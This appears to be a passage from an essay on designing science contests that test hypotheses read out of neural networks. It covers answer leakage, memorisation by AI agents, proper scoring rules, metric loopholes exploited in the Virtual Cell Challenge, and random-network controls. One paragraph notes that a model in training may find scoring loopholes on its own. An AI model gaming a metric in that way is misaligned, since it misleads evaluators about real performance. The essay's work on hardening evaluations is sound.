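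Most CACHE challenges take 18 to 24 months, and some take longer, according to *Frequently Asked Questions* from Conscience, the Canadian non-profit that runs the contest. The sixth challenge began in May 2024, and its second-round molecules were still being tested in August 2026, according to Conscience (2026). The seventh began in August 2025, and a year later the supplier was still preparing the first 1,500 of 2,500 molecules for shipment. Much of the time is spent making and moving physical materials. In June 2023, CACHE announced that 714 molecules for the first challenge had arrived from Ukraine and that it expected to release all the data in December.

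### Running one large experiment in advance

The Virtual Cell Challenge shows how to get many answers at once. The Arc Institute, a biology research organisation in California, asks entrants to predict how silencing one gene in a cell will affect the others. Chen explains in *How Science Competitions Fuel Biology Breakthroughs* that Arc's researchers silenced genes in human embryonic cells and measured gene activity in individual cells. For the 2025 contest, they gave entrants the results for 150 silenced genes as training data, used another 50 for a public leaderboard, and held back 100 for the final ranking.

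Because the results already existed, testing an extra entrant cost almost nothing. CACHE has room for 25 teams at a time, whereas Arc Institute's *Virtual Cell Challenge 2025 Wrap-Up* reports that more than 1,200 teams submitted results and more than 300 made final submissions. The contest also took months instead of years, although deciding how to score the predictions proved difficult.

If the answers exist in advance, somebody must guard them, and the training data and the final test will share a laboratory, a type of cell and a method of sample preparation. A network could learn a quirk of Arc's procedure from the 150 training genes and score better on the other 100 because of it, much as a network can learn the tint of one hospital's slides. For claims about the world, organisers should have a second laboratory repeat some of the experiments, preferably in another type of cell.

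### Which claims could get enough tests

The table gives rough estimates, for a contest with one or two partner laboratories.

| Claim read out of a network | Best source of answers | Tests in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Silencing gene A reduces the activity of gene B | One large commissioned experiment | Hundreds of silenced genes |
| A certain DNA pattern helps a protein to attach | Commissioned experiments on many short DNA sequences | Thousands of sequences |
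| A certain sequence pattern binds zinc | Structures about to become public | Dozens or more, but laboratories choose the proteins |
| A neuron responds more to corners than to edges | Commissioned recordings from animals | Dozens of neurons |
| A blood or tissue pattern reveals a disease | Private hospital samples, or patients followed over time | One or two groups of patients |

Gene silencing is the best place to start. Researchers have already extracted claims about gene control from networks, the experiments are routine, and one run can test hundreds of claims. Short DNA sequences are at least as plentiful, but most experiments on them put the DNA in an artificial setting, so a rule that passes might still fail in a living genome. A few edits to real genomes, like those BPNet's developers made, could check the most interesting rules.

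Medicine is harder because testing a single claim requires so many people. For a classifier with an AUROC of 0.75, 100 patients and 100 healthy controls would give a 95 per cent interval from about 0.68 to 0.82. That is much more precise than Goodfire's test on 25 people, but few hospitals have 200 suitable blood samples to spare. Organisers can sequence the blood once and test many claims on the same data. For example, one entrant might predict a pattern in fragment length and another a pattern in methylation. These tests would not be independent, however. If the clinic handled patients' blood differently from the controls' blood, that difference could make several false claims pass.

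### Keeping the answers out of reach

A result that nobody has measured can't leak. If organisers borrow results or run experiments in advance, they have to consider everything that an entrant's software may have read or could still look up.

Organisers can start by setting a date after which entrants may not change or retrain their networks. In a contest on network internals, this is less of a burden than it sounds, since researchers can spend months studying a network after its training is finished. But this isn't sufficient, because the person or AI agent interpreting the network can still read new papers. Organisers therefore need to apply a cutoff date to the whole method, including any language model that turns features into hypotheses.

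That date is hard to check when the developer doesn't disclose the training data. Tu (2026), in *Claude was trained on protein sequences at scale*, gave language models the start of a little-studied protein and asked for the next amino acid. Anthropic's latest Claude models could predict it, but failed when Tu shuffled the sequence. They also succeeded on 56 proteins that first became public in August 2026 and had no close relative among older ones, which suggests that they had learned general patterns as well as particular sequences. Organisers could likewise compare an entrant's scores on targets that became public before and after the training data ended. If the score falls sharply on the later targets, the earlier successes probably came from memory.

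Agents that can search databases are a bigger problem. In December 2026, *Dream-Folding-Bench* (Zheng, 2026) tested 12 coding agents, which are language models that write and run their own programs, on the protein targets from CASP16. The agents had a fixed amount of time and could not use other neural networks such as AlphaFold. With access to databases of sequences and structures, the best agent, Claude Fable 5.2, had an average GDT_TS of 56.9. Without the databases, the best average was 24.1, and Chen describes predictions that score in the 20s and 30s as nothing like the real structure.

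The difference of almost 33 points doesn't mean that the agents cheated, because looking up related proteins is a normal part of structure prediction. With the databases, the agents came close to AlphaFold3 on targets that had a closely related structure, but they scored less than half as much as AlphaFold3 when a search found no such structure. However, CASP16 took place in 2024, so an agent with a current database could in principle look up many of the answers. An organiser who reuses old targets needs to supply a copy of the database from before the answers came out.

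A model cut off from the databases can still draw on what it remembers. Ouyang argues in *Frontier models fold proteins with recall, not reasoning* that memory accounts for the recent success of general-purpose AI models at protein folding. Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) report in *ReproBAIT* on a test by the UK's AI Security Institute of whether agents could rebuild published biology tools. The agents had no internet access and had to perform well on data they had not seen. The team also checked for memorisation and found moderate evidence of it.

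Organisers can at least find out later whether their own questions have leaked. Romero Lab, a research group at Duke University, hides a unique 16-character string in each task of its protein-design benchmark. If a future model can reproduce the string, its training data probably included the task. This check doesn't detect copies of the task that omit the string.

Entries should also stay secret until the experiment is over. If the laboratory knows what an entrant predicted, it may repeat a measurement that disagrees and accept one that agrees. Entrants may also fear that a rival will copy a good hypothesis. A sealed submission solves both problems. The entrant runs the file through a hash function, which turns it into a short code, and publishes only the code. After the experiment the entrant reveals the file, and anyone can recompute the code to check that the file is the same. For a short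 prediction such as "up", a rival could try every possible answer until the code matched, so the entrant should add some random text to the file before hashing it. Organisers should count every entry that is never revealed as a failure. Otherwise an entrant could seal both "up" and "down" and reveal only the right one.

Sending an entrant's program to a hospital is often easier than sending patients' records out. The entrant would submit finished code, such as a formula for the 11 measures of fragment length. The hospital would run it on a computer without internet access and return only a score. The data would stay private and could be reused in another round.

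Entrants could still work out the answers from their scores. Suppose the test has 100 patients and the hospital reports the exact accuracy after each run. An entrant could change the prediction for one patient, see whether the accuracy rises or falls, and so learn that patient's diagnosis. After about 100 runs the entrant would know every diagnosis. The hospital should therefore allow only one run per entry on the final data and provide a separate set of patients for practice, as Arc did with its 50 leaderboard genes.

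## Scoring a hypothesis instead of a structure

A hospital that runs an entrant's formula on private samples can report an AUROC. Somebody still has to decide how high the AUROC must be for the claim to count as true, how much credit to give a true claim, and what happens if the result is too uncertain to decide either way.

CASP's assessors seldom face these decisions for single proteins. A protein with one stable shape has one answer that specialists accept, and Chen says this clear-cut endpoint helped make protein structure a good subject for a critical assessment. GDT_TS gives partial credit, so a prediction with one misplaced loop still scores well. All entrants predict the same protein, so nobody gains by choosing an easy one. The errors also have a physical meaning. Chu points out in *Virtual Cell Challenge Shenanigans* that CASP measures where atoms are in space, whereas people have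 no intuition for what a list of 18,000 gene activities should look like.

An entry might claim that silencing gene A reduces the activity of gene B. The experiment might find a drop of 3 per cent when the entrant expected 50, or a large drop in liver cells and none in neurons, and specialists could argue for years over whether the claim was right. A contest can avoid this argument by scoring each entry only on the measurement and threshold it states.

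### Scoring a probability

If entrants state how likely each prediction is to come true, organisers need a formula that compares the stated probability p with the outcome o, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed the squared difference in 1950:

Brier score = (p − o)²

Lower scores are better. An entrant who gives a claim a probability of 0.8 scores 0.04 if it proves true and 0.64 if it proves false. If the entrant does this for ten claims and six prove true, the mean score is (6 × 0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 10 = 0.28. The entrant was right more often than not, but still did worse than someone who knows nothing and answers 0.5 every time, which scores 0.25.

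The logarithmic score is −ln p for a success and −ln (1 − p) for a failure. It puts the same three strategies in the same order:

| Probability given to all ten claims | Mean Brier score | Mean logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.28 | 0.78 |
| 0.6 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.69 |

The entrant looks overconfident but could have been unlucky. If ten claims each really had an 80 per cent chance of success, six or fewer would succeed about 12 per cent of the time.

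Both formulas are proper scoring rules, which means that entrants get the best expected score by stating what they believe. If an entrant believes the chance is q but states p, the expected Brier score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

The entrant can't change the last term, and the term before it is smallest when p equals q. The expected logarithmic penalty is also smallest when p equals q, but this isn't true of other reasonable-looking formulas. If organisers used the absolute difference between p and o, an entrant who believed the probability was 0.6 would expect a penalty of 0.48 for reporting 0.6 and only 0.40 for claiming certainty.

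The Brier score is a safer choice than the logarithmic score for laboratory claims because it never exceeds 1. The logarithmic score of a failed prediction is 4.6 if the entrant gave it a probability of 0.99, and infinite if the entrant gave it a probability of 1, so a single botched experiment could ruin an otherwise excellent record.

### Scoring the size of an effect

To score the predicted size of an effect, organisers can ask for an 80 per cent interval, a range that the entrant thinks has a 10 per cent chance of being too high and a 10 per cent chance of being too low. If the range runs from l to u, then

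interval score = (u − l) + 10 × (distance by which the result misses the range)

Again, lower is better. Suppose one entrant predicts that gene B's activity will fall by 30 to 50 per cent and a more cautious one predicts 0 to 80. If the measured fall is 40 per cent, the first entrant scores 20 and the cautious one scores 80. If the fall is 55 per cent, the first entrant's score rises to 20 + 10 × 5 = 70, which is still better than 80. If it is 60 per cent, the first entrant scores 120 and the cautious one wins. A near miss is therefore penalised less than a bad one, much as in GDT_TS.

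The factor of ten makes this rule proper. Raising the upper end by one point always adds one point to the penalty, but removes ten if the result lies above it, so it reduces the expected penalty only while the chance of such a result is more than one in ten. For a 90 per cent interval, the factor would be 20.

Interval scores are in the units of the measurement, so organisers can't simply add a score for gene activity to one for an AUROC. They could first divide each score by the typical spread of that measurement in earlier experiments.

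### Making safe claims earn little

None of these rules stops an entrant from submitting what everybody already expects. Someone who enters ten claims that each have a 98 per cent chance can expect a mean Brier score of about 0.02, better than almost anyone with a new idea will manage. Organisers can correct for this with a base rate, b, which is the probability that a well-informed outsider would have given the claim without seeing the entrant's evidence. The entrant earns the difference between the outsider's Brier score and their own:

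points = (b − o)² − (p − o)²

Now higher is better. The following example is invented.

| | Safe claim | Surprising claim |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.95 | 0.15 |
| Entrant's probability | 0.98 | 0.70 |
| Points if the claim proves true | 0.002 | 0.63 |
| Points if it proves false | −0.06 | −0.47 |
| Expected points if the entrant's probability is right | 0.0009 | 0.30 |

An entrant whose probabilities are right can expect (p − b)² points per claim, so the reward grows with the gap between the entrant's probability, p, and the outsider's, b. Even a hunch with a 30 per cent chance of being right is worth entering if outsiders would have given it 15 per cent. The rule is still proper because the entrant's answer doesn't affect the outsider's score.

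Weather forecasters often divide the two scores instead, and report 1 − (forecaster's score / base-rate score). On single claims this would undo the correction, because the safe claim and the surprising one, if true, would earn nearly the same score (0.84 and 0.88).

For gene silencing, the base rate for "down" can be the share of responding genes that became less active in earlier experiments. For a one-off claim about a disease, outside specialists have to estimate the base rate. Organisers should score these forecasts too, so that a specialist who calls a rival's claim obvious loses points if the claim fails.

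### Comparing entrants who make different claims

When entrants choose their own claims, their raw scores depend on which claims they choose as well as on how well they judge the evidence. Suppose two entrants each make ten claims and judge their evidence perfectly. If one assigns every claim a 60 per cent probability and the other assigns 95 per cent, their expected mean Brier scores are 0.24 and about 0.05. CASP's Z-scores can't correct for this difference, because they compare many entries on the same target, and a claim chosen by an entrant may have only one entry.

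Set questions solve the problem by giving everyone the same claims. When scoring subtracts a base rate, organisers can also fill in that base rate as the answer to any skipped question. This earns zero points, so an entrant with nothing to add can skip a question without penalty.

For entrants' own claims, the base rate acts as a weight for difficulty. Organisers may also want a weight for importance, since a surprising claim can be useless. They would have to set this weight before the test and apply it to both gains and losses. If they doubled only the terms for successes, an entrant who thought a claim had a 0.5 chance of being true would do best by stating 0.67.

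Even with good weights, the entrant has usually chosen the measurement. Stolovitzky, Saez-Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *AI Competitions and Benchmarks*, describe a "self-assessment trap", in which researchers evaluate their methods on data and metrics they chose and unintentionally get a biased result. A contest that lets entrants submit their own claims partly recreates this problem. Assessors should therefore be able to change a threshold, or ask for a different measurement, before the test begins.

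### When the result itself is uncertain

With the invented split of 12 patients and 13 controls, the Alzheimer's classifier's AUROC of 0.78 would be calculated from 156 patient-control pairs. Each patient belongs to 13 of those pairs, so moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would reverse all 13 and lower the AUROC by 0.08.

James Hanley and Barbara McNeil published a formula in 1982 that estimates the standard error, SE, of an AUROC. For an AUROC of A, with m cases and n controls,

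SE² = [A(1 − A) + (m − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / mn

Q₁ = A / (2 − A)

Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A)

Q₁ estimates the chance that two randomly chosen cases both score higher than one control, and Q₂ the chance that one case scores higher than two controls. For an AUROC of 0.78, Q₁ is 0.639 and Q₂ is 0.684. With 12 cases and 13 controls, the standard error is 0.095. The 95 per cent interval, 1.96 standard errors either side of 0.78, is about 0.59 to 0.97. Goodfire's published interval, 0.56 to 0.95, is about as wide.

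Organisers would need about 165 cases and 165 controls to narrow the interval to plus or minus 0.05. The interval narrows roughly with the square root of the number of people, so making it about a quarter as wide takes about 13 times as many people.

A true claim can easily fail a small test. Suppose the classifier's true AUROC is 0.70 and the entry predicts at least 0.65. The measured value would fall below 0.65 about a third of the time with 25 people, but about 4 per cent of the time with 330.

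Organisers can ask entrants for the probability that the measured AUROC, including noise, will be at least 0.65. Every completed test then gets a Brier score, and entrants can allow for a small sample by stating a less extreme probability. Organisers should then publish a separate verdict on the claim. They could call it supported if the whole 95 per cent interval lies above the threshold, contradicted if it all lies below, and undecided otherwise. With a threshold of 0.65, the Alzheimer's claim is undecided.

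If a prize depends on whether the claim is true, an undecided test needs a score of its own. Counting it as a failure would punish the entrant for the organisers' small sample. Organisers could instead estimate the probability w that the claim is true given the data, and use

w(1 − p)² + (1 − w)p²

An entrant who gave a claim a 0.7 probability of being true would receive a penalty of 0.09 if the test clearly supported it, 0.49 if the test clearly refuted it, and 0.25 if the test left a probability, w, of 0.6 that it was true. But calculating w requires an assumption about how likely the claim was before the test, and a losing entrant would have good reason to dispute that assumption. A new contest would do better to score predictions of the measurement itself and keep some money to extend undecided tests once, by a number of samples fixed in advance. If organisers added samples a few at a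 time and stopped when the result looked clear, they would confirm too many false claims.

### How entrants exploited the Virtual Cell Challenge

Silencing one gene produces thousands of measurements, so organisers who want a single ranking have to condense them. The 2025 Virtual Cell Challenge used three metrics, and entrants found a weakness in each.

| Metric | What it measured | How entrants could exploit it |
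|---|---|---|
| Perturbation discrimination score (PDS) | Whether the predicted response was closer to the measured response for the right silenced gene than to those for other silenced genes | Multiply all the predicted changes by a large number |
| Differential expression score (DES) | The share of genes that really changed which the entrant also identified | Name the genes that change in most experiments |
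| Mean absolute error (MAE) | The average error across all genes | Ignore it |

According to LaPierre's *The Real Value of the Virtual Cell Challenge*, the organisers compared each entry with a baseline that predicted the same response for every silenced gene, the average in the training data. On each of the three metrics, an entry scored 1 if it was perfect and 0 if it did no better than the baseline. Its overall score was the average of the three.

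Almost every model did worse than the baseline on MAE, according to Arc Institute. Since a score couldn't fall below 0, entrants had no reason to keep their errors small. The winner's MAE was more than 37 times the baseline's, and that was the lowest in the top ten. LaPierre, who entered the contest, considers this cut-off the biggest mistake. He calculates that all of the top 50 would have had negative overall scores without it. CASP also uses a floor of 0 for Z-scores, which limits the penalty for a bad result on one target, but the floor in this contest let entrants ignore a whole metric.

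They could gain a lot by doing so, because exaggeration helped on PDS. In LaPierre's example, silencing one gene raises the activity of gene G by 1 unit, and silencing another raises it by 0.1. For the first gene, a perfect prediction of 1 is 0.9 units closer to the right answer than to the wrong one, 0.1. A prediction of 10 is 9 units from the right answer and 9.9 from the wrong one, so it is also 0.9 units closer to the right one. A cautious prediction of 0.55 is equally far from both, so it doesn't distinguish them.

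With thousands of genes, exaggeration can even improve the score. Let d be the list of predicted changes, t the true response and s the response to silencing some other gene. If an entrant multiplies every predicted change by c, the squared straight-line distances to the two responses differ by

‖cd − t‖² − ‖cd − s‖² = ‖t‖² − ‖s‖² − 2c(d·t − d·s)

The prediction is closer to the right response when this is negative. The terms ‖t‖² − ‖s‖² favour whichever response is weaker, so a prediction of small changes is often closest to the response of a gene whose silencing did almost nothing. As c grows, the last term dominates, and it depends on whether the predicted pattern of rises and falls matches the true one. The contest added up absolute differences instead of squaring them, but the effect is similar.

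*Effects of Distance Metrics and Scaling on the Perturbation Discrimination Score* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) showed how much the PDS depends on the choice of distance. The paper used measured responses from a cell line called K562 to predict how the contest's stem cells would respond to silencing 115 genes. These predictions scored barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing with the contest's distance, but nearly 0.8 with cosine similarity, which compares the pattern of the responses and ignores their overall size.

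Their team's entry, which scaled up its predictions, came third in the contest. They argue that this isn't hacking, because scaling brings out real information about direction. That is a fair defence of their biology, but a researcher who took the scaled numbers at face value would expect far larger effects than the cells show. For future contests, they suggest scoring by cosine similarity, or by a stricter version that rescales every prediction to the true overall size before measuring distances.

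DES had a different fault. LaPierre split the cells from each silencing experiment into two halves and scored one half as a prediction of the other. The halves should have agreed almost perfectly, but they scored about 39 per cent. The statistical test had picked out many genes with almost no activity, whose apparent changes were noise. Half-samples are noisier than full ones, so the highest achievable score may have been somewhat higher, but no method could have scored near 100 per cent.

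Chu and two classmates found a way to raise DES without knowing anything about the silenced gene. Highly active genes were often listed as "changed", some of them for about 100 of the 150 silenced genes in the training data. *PRiMeFlow* (2026) explains that when an entry named too many changed genes, the scoring program kept those with the largest predicted changes, up to the true number. Entrants also submitted their own control cells for comparison, so Chu set the activity in those cells to nearly zero and submitted the ordinary average as the prediction for every silenced gene. Every gene then appeared to have become more active, with the largest increases in the naturally active ones, so the program selected those.

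On the training data, this gave an overall score of 10.2. The team's earlier attempts had reached 5.8 on the leaderboard genes, after the organisers fixed an error in PDS. The organisers had already blocked a similar trick, in which entrants submitted control cells and predictions on different numerical scales. *Arc Virtual Cell Challenge part 2* (gmdbioinformatics, 2025) reports that such transformations sometimes made random data score better than the top models.

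Entrants can exploit a loophole in the metric without intending to. Turbine's *How did we get a regression model to the top* points out that a model in training can try out a scoring function thousands of times a second, so training alone may lead it to a loophole. Organisers can find many loopholes before launch by scoring deliberately bad entries, such as random numbers, the same answer for every gene, and a reasonable prediction multiplied by 100. They should also score a repeat of the experiment. If a bad entry does well or the repeat does badly, the metric needs to be fixed.

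### What the organisers changed

Arc Institute thought it would be unfair to change the rules during the 2025 contest, so it added a Generalist Prize. It took the 50 entries with the best scores on the original metrics, ranked them on seven metrics, and gave the prize to Altos Labs for the best average rank. LaPierre's own entry, a simple regression, placed very differently depending on the metrics used: 38th in the main contest, tenth in the generalist ranking and first on one of the seven metrics. *The Metric Picks the Winner* (2026) found a similar reversal in predictions of how cells respond to drugs.

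For 2026 the organisers made the task harder and changed the scoring. According to Arc Institute's *The 2026 Virtual Cell Challenge* (2026), entrants received no training set and had to predict responses in cell lines for which they had seen only untreated cells. Three lines were used for the leaderboard and three others for the final ranking.

The new scoring program, *cell_eval2*, uses six metrics. PDS now uses cosine similarity, so multiplying a prediction by 100 no longer helps. Three others measure the size of the error in gene activity, the accuracy of the predicted changes, and the overlap between predicted and real lists of changed genes. The remaining two measure whether the predicted directions are right. On each metric, a score of 0 is equivalent to predicting the average response and 1 to repeating the experiment, so entrants no longer lose marks for failing to predict noise.

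Other researchers use similar scales. Wang, Mahmoudieh and colleagues (2026) report in *Predicting Transcriptional Responses to Diverse Perturbations with CellGemma* that their network recovered 49 per cent of the achievable signal on one measure, while predicting the average recovered 33 per cent. This scale shows both how much the network adds, 16 percentage points, and how much of the achievable signal is still missing, 51 per cent.

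Illumina (2026), a maker of DNA sequencing machines, announced in November that its team had won. DeepTech深科技's *Arc虚拟细胞大赛出结果了，前七名都用真实实验找答案* (2026) reports that the team scored 0.44 and the runner-up 0.33. The second- to seventh-place teams were within 0.02 of one another. Entrants had to submit data for individual cells, and Arc found that changing how these data were generated from the same predicted averages could change a score by 0.004. That is twice the gap between third and fourth place, so the order of those two teams is weak evidence of which one understood the biology better.

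A model could also score well on the six metrics while making large errors. On the leaderboard cell lines, Illumina's model typically predicted about 500 changed genes per silenced gene, whereas the experiments usually found between 22 and 44. The top ten models on the leaderboard also predicted that different cell lines would respond too similarly to silencing the same gene. On a scale where 1 means identical, the similarity between cell lines was 0.77 to 0.89 in their predictions, compared with 0.55 in the experiments.

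The leading teams had started from real experiments in other cells. Of the 300 genes in the final test, 277 already appeared in public data for K562. DeepTech深科技 quotes David Burke, an adviser to Arc, as saying current models add little to what researchers would learn from measurements in another cell line. The average response is therefore too weak a baseline for this task. A contest on network internals should use the known response in another cell line as its base rate.

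Organisers could also choose questions on which copying is likely to fail. Suppose silencing gene A lowers gene B in nine out of ten known cell lines. An entrant who gave a 90 per cent chance of the same effect in a new line would score zero. An entrant who found a reason in a network to expect no effect there, and gave a 30 per cent chance that B would fall, would gain 0.72 points if B stayed the same and lose 0.48 if it fell.

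## Showing that reading the internals earned the score

Suppose the entrant who bet against the base rate was right, and silencing gene A leaves gene B unchanged in the new cell line. The prediction earns a good score. But someone who used the network to predict the effect of silencing A might have got the same answer without looking inside it.

Entrants can be right in at least four ways without learning anything from network internals, and organisers can enter a control for each on the same questions.

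| Why the prediction might have come true anyway | Control |
|---|---|
| The network's ordinary output already predicted it | The same network, used in the normal way |
| The literature already suggested it | Specialists, and a language model with no access to the network |
| Simple statistics were enough | Averages, variances and correlations from the same training data |
| The entrant was lucky | Random answers with the same mix of "up", "down" and "no change" |

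The first control is easy to run with a gene network. Organisers set A's activity to zero in the input and read off the predicted activity of B. The Alzheimer's classifier built on Pleiades outputs only a diagnosis, so organisers cannot get a prediction about fragment length from it. They could instead run the whole classifier on the same patients as the formula with 11 measures. If the two did equally well, reading the internals would not have improved the diagnosis, but it would have replaced a network of 7 billion parameters with a weighted sum. Organisers could also use the same procedure to build a formula from evenly spaced length ranges, which would show whether choosing the ranges with help from Pleiades made any difference.

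Many entrants will use a language model to turn features into hypotheses. The best control for them is the same language model without the features. If the entrant is an AI agent, organisers can run identical copies of it. One copy gets the network's real features, another gets only its inputs and outputs, and a third gets the features with their descriptions shuffled. If the third copy does as well as the first, the content of the features didn't matter.

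### Controls in CASP

CASP already does something similar. In 2024 its organisers ran the public AlphaFold3 server and ColabFold, a server that runs AlphaFold2, on the same targets as the entrants. Since most entrants used AlphaFold in some form, the comparison shows what they added to it. According to *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology*, the AlphaFold3 server's median GDT_TS for single proteins was similar to that of the best group, Yang-Server, but its average was lower because it produced more bad predictions. ColabFold had the same median, but scored more than ten points below AlphaFold3 on seven targets. The best group therefore improved on the servers mostly by avoiding bad predictions, which a ranking of entrants alone would not have shown.

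For drug-like molecules, the organisers also ran AutoDock Vina, a popular program that does not use deep learning. It did poorly, mainly because of one of the four sets of compounds. If Vina had been the only control, the best entrants would have looked impressive, even though AlphaFold3 beat them all.

In the closest precedent, entrants had to pick the most accurate of about 8,040 predicted structures of the same protein. The best groups typically chose a structure whose lDDT, an accuracy score from 0 to 1, was about 0.05 below the best available. Choosing by AlphaFold2's own confidence estimates gave a structure only about 0.02 below the best. The network's ordinary output was therefore a better guide to the accuracy of its structures than the entrants' independent methods.

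### When a simple statistic does better

Neural networks for gene data, such as Geneformer, contain attention weights, which determine how much the network draws on one gene when it processes another. Some researchers have read these weights as a map of which genes control which. *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression* (Kendiukhov, 2026) tested this idea on data from experiments that silenced genes in K562 cells. The task was to identify the genes that responded to each silencing.

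Geneformer's attention weights had an AUROC of 0.70, the same as the ordinary correlation between two genes' activity. The variance of each candidate gene's activity scored 0.88 on its own, even though it contains no information about which gene the experimenters silenced. Variance probably works because genes whose activity varies a lot tend to change in any experiment. Without these comparisons, an entrant could have presented 0.70 as a success, since it is well above guessing.

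Kendiukhov then combined variance with two other simple properties of each gene and checked whether the attention weights added anything. Adding the weights changed the AUROC by −0.0004 across 559,720 pairs of genes. In a different cell line, RPE1, attention scored higher than correlation (0.75 to 0.66), but variance scored 0.87. An organiser using only correlation as a control would have credited the network for the RPE1 result.

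A network's ordinary output can also do worse than simple methods. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared seven deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines at predicting the effects of changing one or two genes, and none of the models did better. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* notes that more recent benchmarks have found metrics on which such networks do better than the baselines, and considers the question open. Organisers therefore need both the network's ordinary output and a simple method as controls, and must choose the metric before they see how each control scores.

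### Networks with random weights

Some findings come from the interpretation method or the input data and would appear even if the network had learned nothing. Researchers can check for this by applying the same method to a network of the same design with random weights.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues did this with saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered most to a network's answer. They replaced the weights of an image classifier with random ones, layer by layer, starting from the output. Two methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same maps throughout, even after the classifier had lost everything it had learned. Their maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines objects and needs no training. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should.

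The team also trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so the networks had to memorise meaningless answers. Guided BackProp's maps still highlighted plausible parts of the image. A doctor who saw such a map over a scan could easily have believed it.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the choice of images was partly responsible. If a picture contains only a single handwritten digit, even a random network's map may highlight the digit, which is the right answer. They built harder tasks, such as pairs of photographs in which only one determined the label. On an image of an espresso beside a baboon, the trained network's map highlighted the espresso, while the random network's map covered both. Guided BackProp and plain gradients passed these tests. A contest should likewise favour questions for which a network that has learned the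 biology ought to give a different answer from one that hasn't.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues later applied the same test to sparse autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025). They trained autoencoders on language networks with up to 6.9 billion weights and on randomised copies of those networks. A language model described each feature from examples of text that activated it, and the team tested how well the description identified other text that activated the feature. In many settings, features from the random networks scored about as well as features from the trained ones.

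However, features from the random networks mostly responded to one word or a few, at every layer. In the trained networks, features in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts. The scores also differed more in small networks. A random network passes on much of the structure in its input, so an autoencoder can find a feature for a particular word even if the network was never trained. Researchers who replied to the study accepted its results but thought the automatic description method explained part of them, according to a comment in the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*.

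Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained network and randomised parts of the autoencoder instead. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 on a test of editing the network's factual knowledge, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for normal autoencoders. The closest matches came from a baseline whose feature directions could turn up to about 37 degrees from their random starting points. That is a lot of freedom in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions are almost always close to 90 degrees apart. When the team fixed the directions completely, the editing score fell to between 0.57 and 0.62. The results are strong evidence against relying on the usual quality scores, as Korznikov and colleagues conclude, but much weaker evidence that training an autoencoder achieves nothing.

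In biology, comparing a trained network with a randomised copy gives different results for different kinds of claim. *InterPLM* found features for up to 143 known biological concepts in a trained protein network and none in a randomised copy. But the randomised copy had hundreds of features for individual amino acids, the letters of a protein sequence. A claim about a binding site would therefore pass this control, but a feature for a single amino acid would not be evidence that the network had learned anything.

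Besides a random network, the network's input is worth testing as a control. *RumiFold* (2026) describes a protein-folding language model that takes the output of an earlier protein network, ESM-C, as input. Of the features that an autoencoder found in one version of RumiFold, 13.7 per cent matched known biological labels, compared with 1.1 per cent for an untrained autoencoder. But 21.3 per cent of the features in the ESM-C input also matched. RumiFold's features carry biological information, but much of it could have come from ESM-C.

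### Using a random network as an entrant

In a contest, the entrant would also apply the whole procedure to a copy of the network with random weights, and submit those predictions alongside the ones from the real network. If people interpret the features, organisers should give them the features from both networks without saying which are which, because they may otherwise try harder with the real ones.

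Comparing an entrant's score with that of one randomly initialised copy of the network is not enough. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026) compared networks trained on recordings of brain waves with random copies of them. For three of six networks, the copies classified sleep stages at least as well as the trained versions. But scores for two random copies of the same network differed by 0.03 on average, and in one case by 0.115. An entrant could beat a low-scoring copy by that much without having learned anything.

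*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends comparing a trained network with several random ones. The title refers to a 2009 experiment in which researchers showed photographs of people to a dead salmon in a brain scanner and found apparently meaningful activity because they had not corrected for the number of tests. If training made no difference, a trained network compared with 20 random copies would come first one time in 21, or 4.8 per cent of the time, so 20 copies are just enough to meet the usual 5 per cent significance level. On set questions, the random copies would cost the laboratory nothing extra.

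Organisers should also decide in advance which control results would defeat a claim. *Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) did this before comparing learned features with random ones on 16 measures. The researchers wrote down that their main claim would stand if the learned features were significantly ahead on at least 12, and that they would describe their contribution differently if the random features scored within noise of them on 8 or more. When they ran the comparison, the learned features did better.

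### Testing the model before the world

Controls show whether an entrant did better than the alternatives, but not whether the entrant described the network correctly. Organisers can test the description by scoring each entry in two stages, first the claim about the model and then the claim about the world.

In the first stage, the entrant predicts how an intervention on the network will affect its output for inputs that the organisers choose. Hu and colleagues recommend stating which quantities should change, where and when, and which should stay the same. Suppose the entrant thinks a feature encodes the rule "A controls B when C is active". Removing the feature should weaken the network's predicted effect of A on B in cells where C is active, and make little difference elsewhere. A general drop in accuracy would not confirm the rule, because removing almost any important feature would cause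 one.

The intervention also needs a control. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), a study of language models, used both a random direction with the same statistical properties as the network's normal activity and a direction found by repeating the whole search with shuffled labels. The second control was harder to beat. Organisers should prefer it because a flexible search can find a direction that changes the output even when the labels are meaningless.

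The attention weights would have failed at this stage. Geneformer has 324 attention heads, the separate units that compute the weights. Kendiukhov ranked them by how well they matched known gene regulation and switched off the top 50. The AUROC went from 0.704 to 0.701, a change that could have been chance. Switching off 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697, a small but statistically clear drop. So the heads that best matched known gene regulation mattered no more to these predictions than others.

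Two stages have four possible outcomes.

**If both claims pass**, that is the best evidence that the entrant learned something about nature from the network. The result still needs the controls, because the network may have learned a fact already in textbooks.

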